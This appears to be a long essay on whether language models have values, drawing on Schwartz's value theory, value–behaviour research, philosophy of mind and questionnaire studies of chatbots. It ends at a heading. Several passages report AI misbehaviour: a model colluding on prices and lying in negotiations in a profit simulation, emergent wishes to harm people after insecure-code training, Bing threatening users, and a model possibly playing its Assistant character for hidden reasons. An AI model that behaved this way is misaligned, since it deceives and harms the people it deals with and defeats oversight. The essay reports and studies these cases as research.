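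It is also uncertain whether there are ten distinct values. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed European Social Survey data from 20 countries and had to merge three pairs of neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, which left seven. This is a much less serious problem for a theory that values form a continuum than for a theory of ten separate values, especially when each value is measured with only two or three portraits.

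Schwartz checked in two ways whether his list was missing any values. He asked researchers in 18 countries to add values that mattered locally and might be missing, and the additions correlated with the existing values much as he expected. He also looked for large empty areas on the maps, which would suggest a missing kind of value, and found none. This second test is limited because an empty area can reveal a gap between known values but not a whole dimension that nobody asked about. Schwartz did consider spirituality as an eleventh value, but dropped it because it didn't play a consistent role across cultures. That was reasonable for a universal list, but it means the list is universal partly because of what he excluded.

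### Starting from the dictionary

Researchers who use the *lexical approach* try to avoid depending on one theorist's list of values. They assume that if a distinction matters to people, their language will eventually have words for it. Personality psychologists used the same idea to arrive at the "Big Five" traits.

Researchers pick out words from a dictionary that could name a guiding principle in someone's life, such as "loyalty" or "thrift". They remove obscure words and near-synonyms, then ask many people to rate how important each remaining word is to them. Finally, they use factor analysis to find groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together, and name each group after the words in it. If people who rate "faith" highly also tend to rate "prayer" and "salvation" highly, the researchers might call that group religiosity.

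Walter Renner did this with German words in Austria in 2003 and found five groups, which he called intellectualism, harmony, religiosity, materialism and conservatism. Boele de Raad and Jan Pieter van Oudenhoven found eight with Dutch words in 2008. Much of this resembles Schwartz's circle, but religiosity is a separate group in Renner's results, whereas Schwartz includes being devout under tradition.

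This approach has its own weaknesses. The number of groups depends on the language and on when the researcher decides to stop splitting them. A language with many words for piety may also make piety look more important than it is. The approach doesn't explain why some groups of values would be compatible and others would conflict. Schwartz's theory does, so the two methods are probably most useful as checks on each other.

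### The values of countries

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, has interviewed national samples in more than a hundred countries. Its best-known results come from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who was first interested in how values seemed to him to be changing in rich countries. He argued that people who grow up in poverty or danger, whom he called materialists, put economic and physical security first, while people who take these things for granted, whom he called postmaterialists, care more about freedom and self-expression. In his shortest test, people choose between two materialist goals for their country, keeping order and fighting rising prices, and two postmaterialist ones, giving people more say in government and protecting freedom of speech.

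Inglehart and his colleagues later placed countries on a map with two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, national pride, abortion and respect for authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and draws on questions about trust in other people, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and the four goals. Sweden scores high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. The United States scores high on self-expression but is more traditional than most rich countries.

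These dimensions describe national averages. Countries that are more religious on average also tend to have more national pride, but within a single country the two are much more weakly correlated, so we can't infer a Swede's values from Sweden's position on the map. Schwartz points out that Hofstede's dimensions also distinguish national cultures but not individual people.

Preferences about a country are attitudes, so different values can lie behind the same answer. In Schwartz's example, someone might choose freedom of speech out of tolerance, or because he belongs to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government will silence it. Answers also depend on economic conditions. Harold Clarke and colleagues showed in 1999 that replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" changed how many people counted as materialists. The jobs version produced more materialists when unemployment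 was high, and the prices version produced more when inflation was high.

When Schwartz compared the four goals with his ten values in seven countries, both postmaterialist goals usually correlated with self-direction and universalism. In Israel, though, the people keenest to give citizens more say were those who valued conformity, security and tradition. Schwartz suggests this was because they hated the policies of the government at the time and felt it wasn't listening to them.

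### Do people act on the values they report?

Schwartz lists studies that connect his ten values with voting, consumer purchases, delinquency, environmental behaviour and the choice of a medical specialty, which suggests that people's answers reflect more than how they like to describe themselves. In one comparison, Israeli students of economics and business scored 3.54 for power on a six-point scale, against 2.66 for humanities students, and they also scored higher on achievement. Choosing a university course is a serious commitment, so this is better evidence of a link with behaviour than another questionnaire would be. But the comparison included only 83 students, and studying economics or business might itself have changed their values.

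The correlations vary a great deal in size. Tradition correlated at 0.48 with religiosity in Israel. Power correlated at 0.42 with being domineering towards other people. In South Africa, hedonism correlated at only 0.12 with drinking alcohol. One way to read such numbers is to take the people who are above the median on a value and ask how many are also above the median on the behaviour. If both follow a bell curve, the share is

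$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This is 50% for $r = 0$, the same as chance, 54% for $r = 0.12$, 60% for $r = 0.3$ and 66% for $r = 0.48$. Knowing a person's values helps predict what she will do, but predictions about individuals would often be wrong.

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that values differ greatly in how strongly they relate to the everyday behaviours that express them. The relationship was strong for stimulation and tradition; moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction; and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

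Benevolence predicts little behaviour, even though people rank it first almost everywhere. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms are responsible. If everyone in an office helps a new colleague because it would be rude not to, the people who value benevolence most and least behave identically. People face no similar pressure to go skydiving, so whether they do it depends more on what they like. On this account, benevolence may still motivate those who hold it, but its effect is hard to see in the data. The explanation is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since a weak correlation can be attributed to a norm unless someone measures the norm separately.

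Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, agree that researchers have usually found weak to moderate relations, but argue that a single correlation hides differences between people. They estimated the relation at different levels of importance and found that it was stronger among people who gave a value high importance than among those who gave it low importance. This held even for how much people spent on clothes and shoes, where circumstances leave less room for choice. The pattern makes sense, since a man who cares nothing for tradition might still go to church every Sunday because his wife does or because he likes the singing.

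Measurement error also makes the link look weaker than it is. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation we would see with perfect measures, the one we should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{obs}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_v\,\rho_b}$$

where $\rho_v$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the measures of the value and the behaviour. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37.

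In much of this research, including that of Lee and colleagues, people report their own behaviour. This can cause an error in the other direction, making values seem to predict behaviour better than they do. A woman who likes to think of herself as adventurous may rate stimulation highly and also remember more adventures than she had. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* covers reports made in real time as well as from memory. Real-time reports leave less room for faulty memory, but they are still self-reports.

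The overall pattern of correlations is stronger evidence than any single one. If values motivate behaviour, a behaviour should correlate positively with several neighbouring values and negatively with the opposite ones. An attitude showed this pattern among German respondents, whose belief in obedience and discipline correlated at 0.54 with conformity, at about 0.3 with the neighbouring values of security and tradition, and at −0.40 with self-direction. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* tested the nineteen values far from the Western universities where much of the early work took place. Eleven of them correlated more strongly with their own behaviours than with those of any other value, when chance alone would produce about one. However, humility and stimulation fell outside the predicted order.

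Larger datasets give similar results. Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004), in *Values and religiosity*, combined 21 samples from 15 countries and found that religious people tend to favour conservation values. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024), which covers 176,216 people in 78 countries, reports that people who focus on others, including those with socially focused values, generally do more to help and less to harm. More surprisingly, people focused on themselves tended to score higher on both antisocial and prosocial outcomes, although the link with prosocial outcomes varied a lot between countries. That link may exist because some people give to charity to be seen giving.

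None of these correlations shows that values cause behaviour. Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland tested this experimentally in 2002. In one study, they used an apparently unrelated task to bring environmental values to some participants' minds. All participants then chose between television sets that differed in environmental impact and other features. The task made people choose greener sets only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves. So a value seems to affect behaviour only when it is central to a person's self-image and something brings it to mind at the right moment.

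Oyserman draws a similar conclusion from later experiments. People who valued loyalty and authority trusted the government more, but only when the context brought to mind something relevant, such as defence spending, rather than health care. Many experiments that used subtle reminders to change behaviour have since failed to replicate, so this evidence deserves some caution. Oyserman herself says that questions persist about whether values are "real", in the sense that they can be shown to cause behaviour.

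### Could values be mostly talk?

The sociologist Ann Swidler argued in 1986 that culture shapes action mainly by giving people a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles, and that people pursue the ends their tools are good for. She was rejecting the usual view among social scientists, that culture gives people ends and they then look for ways to reach them. A teenager from a poor neighbourhood may want the same steady career as a doctor's son, but if he has never learned how to talk to an interviewer or deal with an office, he may build his life around things he already does well, such as being a loyal friend.

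Swidler's best historical example reverses a famous argument by Max Weber, who traced the discipline of early capitalists to the Calvinist search for signs of salvation. The Calvinists' descendants kept working hard long after they had stopped worrying about salvation. If ends drove action, Swidler reasoned, people would instead keep their ends and change their methods when circumstances changed. She made an exception for unsettled times such as revolutions and religious revivals, when explicit beliefs can govern behaviour directly because people are still learning new habits.

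A person's skills might shape both what he does and what he says he values, so the correlations in the previous part don't refute her account, but they do suggest it is incomplete. The students of economics and humanities could presumably all have coped with either subject, so skills alone would not explain why those who wanted power were more likely to choose economics.

Gregory Maio and James Olson raised a different doubt in 1998. They suspected that many values are *truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone has thought about. To test this, they asked people to rate values such as helpfulness and equality, had some participants write down their reasons, and then asked everyone to rate the values again. Those who had listed reasons changed their ratings more than those who had not. When the researchers gave people arguments for the values beforehand, listing reasons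 no longer had this effect. Without those arguments, people seem to have found fewer reasons for their values than they expected.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Kluckhohn did, that a value comes with a justification, but a value could still motivate someone who can't defend it. Most people would struggle to say why loyalty matters, yet many of them would refuse to testify against a brother. Maio, Olson and two colleagues reported in 2001 that people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality went on to treat others more equally, so reasons may strengthen an existing link between values and behaviour.

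The sociologist Stephen Vaisey answered Swidler in 2009. Part of the evidence for her view comes from interviews, in which people contradict themselves, fall back on clichés and can't explain their choices. Vaisey argued that these failures reflect how well people can explain themselves. He thought that most judgement is fast and automatic, and that people add the reasons afterwards. He compared an interview to describing a face to a police artist, which few people do well, and a survey question to picking the same face out of a line-up, which is much easier.

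Vaisey tested the idea with a survey in which American teenagers chose how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. The four options were to do what made them happy, do what helped them get ahead, follow the advice of a parent or another adult, or do what God or scripture says. Many of the teenagers who also gave long interviews could say little about how they told right from wrong. Yet the teenagers' survey answers helped predict behaviour such as drinking, cheating at school and volunteering more than two years later, even after he allowed for family background, friends and religious involvement.

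This is good evidence that a fixed-choice question can pick up something that matters for behaviour and that people can't put into words. The study wasn't an experiment, so an unmeasured factor such as temperament could explain both the answers and the behaviour. The finding is also compatible with Swidler's argument, because people can only act on their values in ways they know how to.

Psychologists expect a person's values to show up as tendencies in behaviour. People who give a value more weight than others do should act on it somewhat more often, particularly when something brings it to mind and no norm makes everyone behave alike. They should also do things that express the opposite values less often. Walking past someone who needed help once doesn't show that a man lacks benevolence. If researchers required a perfect match between what people say they value and what they do, they would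 have to conclude that hardly anybody has values.

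## Which parts of the definition can apply to a language model?

Researchers assume that people meet most of the definition. They would give a schoolteacher a questionnaire without first checking that she has preferences and thinks some things are worth wanting. They can't assume either about a language model.

The definition has five elements: preference, breadth and duration, desirability, ranking, and motivation. To apply an element to a model, we need to know what the model would have to do to satisfy it and what evidence would show that it doesn't.

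### What each element would require of a model

Preference is the easiest to carry over. When an answer could go either way, one side has to come up more often, and the content of the options has to be the reason. Suppose a model recommends the secure job to our student with probability $p_1$ when the prompt lists it first and $p_2$ when the prompt lists it second. Then

$$\text{lean} = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}, \qquad \text{order effect} = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$$

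If $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.1, the lean is 0.5, so the model has no preference between the jobs and usually picks whichever comes first. If $p_1$ is 0.7 and $p_2$ is 0.6, the lean is 0.65 and the order effect is 0.05, so the model has a modest preference for the secure job.

A model that favours permanent contracts may only have learned that careers columns recommend them. To value security, it would also have to favour caution when users ask about savings, mountaineering or moving abroad. The "lasting" part of the definition has to be adapted, because a model's parameters stay fixed after training and each conversation starts from nothing unless the chatbot has a memory feature. For a model, "lasting" should mean that the same tendency appears again in new conversations. Researchers have to test again when the developer releases a new version.

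To rank values, a model must favor some over others when they conflict, in a fairly consistent order. If a model chooses at random between each pair of three outcomes, two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are circular (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A). So a model whose answers are circular about a quarter of the time shows no ranking. A model also shows no ranking if it rates every value as very important and then chooses each equally often whenever two conflict.

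In the social scientists' definition, a value motivates someone if it influences what they do, whether or not feelings are involved. For a model, the value has to affect what it writes or chooses. Researchers can test this by changing a model's internal features, which psychologists can't do with people. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which amplifying features linked to sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), secrecy or sarcasm made the model's answers show more of the same trait. Traits aren't values, but the same method could show whether whatever represents security inside a model affects its advice. If amplifying it changed the model's vocabulary but none of its recommendations, the model's talk of security wouldn't be evidence that security motivates it.

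Desirability is the hardest part of the definition to apply to a language model. Kluckhohn required that a person think it proper to want the thing and be able to justify wanting it. A model can write a justification of anything, so its justifications alone prove little. A better test is whether the model's reasons constrain its advice. Suppose a model recommends being gentle with a friend who wrote a terrible novel, because bluntness would hurt him. The advice should change if the user adds that the friend hates tact and has begged for bluntness, but not if she merely says that she disagrees. A model that fails this test is producing reasons to suit the listener. If a model passes, its reasons work as standards in the text it writes, but it would still be unclear whether anything in the model considers anything desirable.

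### What would count as having no value system?

The question of which value system a model has, *if any*, only makes sense if some results would count as "none". These would:

- When researchers repeat a question, the answers are no more lopsided than coin tosses.
- The answers are lopsided, but the wording decides which way. The model favours the first option, or the word "yes", or whatever the user seems to want to hear.
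- The order of its values changes completely with the persona, and no default order comes back when researchers take the persona away.
- Every value gets about the same weight.
- The model ranks values consistently on questionnaires, but the ranking has no connection with its advice or its choices. It would then have a stable way of talking about values and nothing more.

Most real results will fall between these patterns and perfect consistency. It helps to split a model's score for a value $v$ in a context $c$ into three parts:

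$$s_{vc} = m_v + d_{vc} + e$$

Here $m_v$ is the model's average score for that value over many contexts, $d_{vc}$ is the shift that this context causes, and $e$ is random variation. A model might average 4.6 for security and 3.9 for stimulation. Security stays ahead if an irrelevant change of context moves each score by 0.1, but if the change moves them by 2, we can learn almost nothing from the averages about what the model will favour next.

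The shift should count against the model only when the change of context is irrelevant. A model can reasonably stress safety to someone buying a chainsaw and creativity to someone writing a poem. Similarly, a model that plays a miser because a user asked it to is following an instruction, so that shift shouldn't count against it either. The shifts need not be zero, since people's scores also change when they answer the same questionnaire again a few weeks later.

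### The definitions researchers have written for models

Many researchers avoid the harder elements by writing a new definition. Huang and colleagues call a value any "normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response" to a subjective question. They cite Rokeach, who saw values as standards that guide ongoing activity, and the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. The word "normative" keeps some of Kluckhohn's desirability, and the influence on the response is a kind of motivation. But a single reply is enough to show a value, so a model that suggests reshaping a dull job has expressed "personal agency" even if it never suggests anything similar again. Huang and colleagues think narrow labels are useful because autonomy means different things for a patient and a learner. That's reasonable, but many of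 their values are much narrower than Schwartz's.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) define AI values as "behavioural traits expressible through LLM generations" in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*. They think Schwartz's scheme suits chatbots badly, partly because it presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world. Some of its items, such as the one about wanting to be spoiled, are also absurd for a chatbot. The values they study include deception and violence as well as honesty and empathy, so a value in their sense doesn't have to be desirable to anyone. Their definition also doesn't distinguish values from traits. A person can value honesty and still lie, but by this definition a model that writes dishonest text lacks the value of honesty.

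*Do LLMs Have Values?* defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" that its subjective judgements reflect across diverse contexts. It defines human values separately, as socially and culturally shaped principles that guide judgement and behaviour. The word "latent" makes the definition for models a stronger claim than the previous two definitions, because it implies that something beneath a model's answers produces them. The paper bases its argument for this on two behaviours. Models "swing", giving different answers when asked again, but they also show "rigidity", returning to the same stances and resisting correction. Some of the evidence for rigidity comes from a task in which models predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. Models often repeat the same wrong answer in this task, and although such a mistake may well be latent and stable, it isn't a value.

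The fourth definition comes from economics. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat a value system as a utility function over outcomes. They ask a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, with options ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. If its preferences are nearly complete and transitive, they conclude that it has coherent values and isn't just repeating opinions. Coherence rules out random answers, but a model that always preferred whichever outcome came first alphabetically would also have complete and transitive preferences. Another problem is that a ranking of outcomes can't easily capture values about how to act, such as those of someone who won't lie even to stop two other people from lying.

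| Definition | Preference | Broad and lasting | Desirable | Ranked | Motivating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Kept, as a tilt in one response | Dropped | Partly kept, as "normative" | Dropped | Kept |
| Arora and colleagues | Dropped | Partly kept, since a trait is a tendency | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| *Do LLMs Have Values?* | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Partly kept, as "structure" | Kept for judgements, not actions |
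| Mazeika and colleagues | Kept, for outcomes only | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Claimed, but not required |

So two studies can both report that models have values but use "values" to mean different things. A model could express clarity in thousands of replies, which Huang and colleagues would count as a value, and still prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The argument that models can't have values

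Arora and colleagues remark that AI systems don't have agency or beliefs as people do. Many people share this view, and the objection behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Only an agent with beliefs can hold a value.
2. Language models aren't agents and don't have beliefs.
3. So when a model's text seems to express a value, the value really belongs to other people.

The link between values and agency is plausible. *What are large language models doing* (Frankish, 2024) points out that we converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe the other person may know it. Similarly, a friend who tells the student to take the secure job wants her to be safe and believes that small companies often fail. If he neither wanted the one nor believed the other, it would be odd to say he had expressed a value.

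Social scientists attribute values to things without minds, such as nations, and Kluckhohn allowed for values that are characteristic of a group. But a nation's values depend on its people having values, so this is only weak support for attributing values to a model. Values in the full sense therefore seem to require agency, though Arora and colleagues wrote their definition so that it wouldn't.

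It's much less clear that models have no agency. By agency, Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. In a simulation they mention, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. That looks like agency by their definition, but the instructions supplied the goal. The episode shows that a model can pursue a goal, but it gives less evidence about whether the model has goals of its own.

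Two arguments cast doubt on whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss one based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, which holds that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. A model stops learning after training, so perhaps it has no beliefs. One reply is that a model can still respond to evidence within a conversation, and might have beliefs that are active there without storing any permanently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises nearly the opposite problem. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. If a person changed his mind that easily, we would wonder whether he had believed anything in the first place.

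These worries show that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are unlike ours, but not that it has none. If a model recommends the permanent job because it is safer, then changes its recommendation when it is told that the employer is going bankrupt, it is keeping track of something about the world.

### Does the text just carry other people's values?

The conclusion that a model's values belong to other people needs separate support, because even if models can't hold values, their text may seem to express some that nobody holds.

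The best evidence that a language model can take on a culture's values comes from its training text. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, studied GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. More than 93% of its training data was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's people. The researchers gave it texts that expressed values from several countries, some of them at odds with majority opinion in the United States, and found that the values in its output sometimes shifted toward American ones. The large amount of American text in its training data explains this shift without supposing that GPT-3 had changed its beliefs.

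In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use "bibliotechnism" for the general idea that models, like printing presses or photocopiers, pass on content without creating any. They defend it up to a point, since even new sentences can inherit their meaning from the people who used the words before. But bibliotechnism has difficulty explaining how a model can make up a name and use it for something new, because no earlier author used that name for that thing. They argue that the easiest explanation attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to the model.

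Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than the photocopier view. They argue that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that writes "security matters" hasn't told us anything, and its text can't transmit anyone's opinion either. The student would still read the words, though, and they would still tend to favour one of her two jobs.

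The people who wrote the training text disagree with each other, which is a simpler problem for the idea that the model's values belong to them. If a slim majority of the careers advice in that text is cautious, a program that always picks the most likely word can give cautious advice every time. The writers supplied the caution, but it became unanimous only because of how the program picks words.

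A value you got from someone else can still be your own. If the student got her love of security from her parents, who lost their house when she was small, it is still hers. So we can't decide whether a model's values are its own by looking at where they came from.

### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*. People often take this stance towards machines. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", and says such talk is harmless because nobody takes it seriously, but that the case of language models is less clear.

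A stronger view, *interpretationism*, holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this stance predicts well. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the system's desires are then the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, add a condition from Dennett that talk of mental states must predict behaviour more efficiently than a lower-level description does. A chatbot probably meets this condition, because nobody can work out its next reply by doing sums with billions of numbers, whereas assuming that it favours security may give a decent guess in a second.

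Dispositional accounts of desire support much the same conclusion. They hold that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe would bring it about. On these accounts, the student's chatbot would want her to be safe if it recommended the permanent job, changed its recommendation when told of the bankruptcy, and suggested an emergency fund if she took the risky job anyway. A chatbot that had only learned to favor the word "permanent" would recommend the permanent job but do neither of the other two things.

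On either view, whether models have desires becomes largely a matter of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a model's behaviour might be too disorganised for the model to count as having desires, and the patterns that would amount to having no value system are forms of disorganisation. So a researcher who accepts the reply still needs to run the experiments.

### Would a thermostat have values too?

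The usual objection to this reply is that it attributes mental states to too many things. We can predict a thermostat's behavior well by assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it's 18. DeVita raises this objection about artificial systems in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* gives one answer, that the stance is most useful for machines whose workings are obscure and less useful for transparent ones like thermostats. "It switches the boiler on below 20 degrees" is as short as an explanation based on what the thermostat wants, and it leaves nothing out. This answer helps, but it has the odd consequence that a thermostat might gain desires if enough people forgot how thermostats work.

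Under the definition of a value, a thermostat doesn't have one, even if it wants a warm room. That want would be only a very thin desire, because it covers one quantity in one room and isn't ranked against any others. More elaborate machines get closer. Imagine a system that runs a large office building and trades warmth against air quality and electricity costs in hundreds of rooms, always in the same order of priority. It has preferences, some breadth, a ranking and plenty of effect on the world. But it obviously lacks the element of desirability, since it has no standards for judging what it or anyone else does.

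Three of the four definitions above drop desirability, which makes them easier for models to satisfy. But without desirability, we may have to accept that an air-conditioning system has values. People who find this ridiculous have a reason to keep desirability, even though it is the hardest element to test.

*AI and World Models* (2026) raises a different objection, calling the stance dangerous because people instinctively attribute feelings and even consciousness to anything that can converse with them. That's a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show whether a particular attribution is wrong. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that models are at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". These terms let people discuss the behaviour without first settling whether the beliefs are real. In *On and Contra Chalmers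 on LLM Interlocutors*, a response to a paper of the same title that Chalmers circulated the year before his talk, Congdon (2025) argues that philosophers will eventually have to settle that question. They may have to, but psychologists can study a chatbot's leanings before they do.

### Whose values would they be?

If a model's text does reflect a value system, it still isn't obvious who or what holds it. The developer is one candidate. Anthropic has written a long description of the character it wants Claude to have, which it calls a constitution, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this document helps constitute Claude. But a developer can create a character without sharing its values, as a novelist can create a miser without being one. The developer is still responsible for the model it releases. Training also has effects that developers don't intend. When researchers trained a model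 to write insecure computer code, it began to express a wish to harm people in conversations about unrelated topics.

The network itself is another candidate, but Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) reject it in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a model as a simulator that can play any number of characters, or *simulacra*, but has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. On this view, it was playing parts common in fiction, such as the rejected lover. They argue that "it is role-play all the way down", so a user who provokes a chatbot into abuse hasn't exposed its true nature.

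Shanahan and colleagues also think a model never fully commits to one character, and they compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot makes up answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object. Similarly, several characters with different values may all be consistent with the conversation so far. Shanahan and colleagues admit that a model could avoid this problem in the game by writing the object down in notes the user can't see, and many newer models do write out their reasoning before they answer. They were also writing about models before post-training, when developers try to settle on one character.

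Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, reach a similar view through experiments. They call a model a "superposition of perspectives" and argue that treating it as an individual is a mistake. A perspective is broader than a character, since a computer log or a page of code has one too. They gave an early ChatGPT model Schwartz's portraits after chats about chess, grammar or jokes, and in formats such as C++ code. Changing the topic and changing the format each produced detectable shifts in all ten values. The code format, for example, lowered benevolence, universalism and self-direction compared with an ordinary chat.

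This makes it hard to describe *the* values of that model. But a detectable shift can still be small, and people also always answer questionnaires in some particular situation. It matters more whether a model has a default that it returns to, and later work suggests that some models do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* describes the swings as movement around a stable centre. Marks and colleagues report evidence that models have an internal direction corresponding to how Assistant-like they are, that this direction exists before post-training, and that post-training makes one end of it the default. Emotional conversations can still move a model away from that default.

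Marks and colleagues therefore attribute the values to the Assistant, the character that post-training draws out. They compare the network to an author, and think it makes sense to discuss the values of a character in a story it writes, even if attributing values to the network itself is questionable. They aren't sure this account is complete, and they contrast two extreme pictures. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the other, the network is an alien creature (a "shoggoth", after H. P. Lovecraft's monsters) that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. If the second picture were right, researchers could measure the Assistant's values perfectly and still not know what the system would do.

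Other philosophers doubt that the character exists. Keeling and Street describe the view of Jonathan Birch, who in 2025 called the companion in a chat an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, and only the text of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street answer that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict the other. It was never inside a particular machine, so it can continue when the machine changes.

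Keeling and Street accept that a character doesn't always have a mind just because attributing one to it helps predict what it does. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, you can predict much of the game from the queen's bad temper. But you can predict it more reliably by treating the friends as players who are pretending, which also explains why the queen disappears when a phone call interrupts the game. So the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no such player behind it. That seems to depend on the operating-system picture, because a shoggoth would be such a player. They present their case as plausible rather than proven, since it assumes interpretationism.

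Chalmers also thinks that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This makes it hard to apply the word "lasting" in the definition of a value. On this view, if the student opens a new chat tomorrow, she will meet a different entity, and yesterday's adviser will have held its values for only about ten minutes. The new one will probably give similar advice, because the same trained network produces both. A person both holds a value and lasts, but with a language model, the conversation's character may hold the value while what lasts is the network's tendency to produce characters who hold it.

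## What do models answer on human value questionnaires?

Giving a model a questionnaire is the easiest way to study its values. The questions already exist, a run takes minutes, and researchers can compare the model's answers with those of thousands of people. Marilù Miotto and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in 2022, and researchers have since tested more than a hundred models.

Some studies support the usual summary of the results, that models care about other people and not about power, but the largest study doesn't. There are also several ways for a model to score high on kindness without valuing it.

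### How a chatbot fills in a questionnaire

In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues report testing four chatbots in August 2023: Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used a revised version of Schwartz's portraits, with 57 items, three for each of his nineteen values. One benevolence item describes people who find it important to respond to others' needs and who try to support those they know.

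A person answers each item by saying how much she is like the description. The researchers assumed that a chatbot has no values or personality to consult, so they told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each item matched that style. This produced answers, but they reflect what the developer presumably wanted, and most companies want a chatbot that sounds kind. The answers don't show whether the model itself holds those values.

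The models answered on the portraits' usual six-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researchers gave each model the whole questionnaire ten times, in separate browser tabs, and averaged the answers. The results were much the same when they slightly reworded the instruction.

The researchers then centred the scores, as psychologists do for people, and compared them with published scores from 53,472 people in 49 countries. All four models scored higher than the human sample on universalism and self-direction, and lower on achievement, power and security.

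The four profiles differed enough for a statistical procedure to tell the models apart. The profiles also strongly predicted which side a model took in mental health dilemmas that set two values against each other. Researchers compared chatbots again in February 2025, and one researcher recalls in Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots* that Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek were particularly concerned with following rules, while other chatbots leaned towards self-direction.

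Hadar-Shoval and colleagues report that the questionnaire was reliable for the models. But ten runs of GPT-4 are not much like ten people, so consistency across runs is weaker evidence than consistency across people that the questionnaire measures anything.

### Items made from real requests for advice

The items on standard questionnaires have probably appeared in models' training data, so a model may be reproducing a pattern it has seen. The items are also abstract, and users rarely ask a chatbot questions like them, such as whether it resembles someone who wants to be rich.

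In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test from 104 real queries, taken from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. They first had GPT-4o write replies that each expressed a chosen value, but only about 11% of the replies matched the intended value. They then had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each query without assigning values. Song and colleagues later used queries of the same kind to compare questionnaires with likely replies.

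To find out which values the replies expressed, they recruited 681 people. About 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and everyone also filled in the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A reply became a benevolence item, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's benevolence scores. A model then rates the same replies on the same six-point scale, and the researchers centre its scores.

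This avoids having a labeller guess which value a text expresses. Such guesses can be very inaccurate. When the researchers used the same method to check samples from two older datasets, only 5% of items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels.

With 46 raters, though, a correlation of 0.3 can easily arise by chance. Of the 5,200 possible pairings of a reply with a value, 549 passed that threshold in one direction or the other, while chance alone would produce a little over 200. So a large minority of the items may have little to do with the value they are supposed to measure. These items should mostly pull a model's scores towards its own average, so they are more likely to hide a difference between values than to create one.

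*Value Portrait* reports that, across 44 models, scores were highest for benevolence, security and self-direction, and lowest for tradition, power and achievement. It also reports that models which reason before answering had higher benevolence scores in several model families, and that larger models drew sharper distinctions between values than smaller ones in the same family.

### 106 models and 95,000 people

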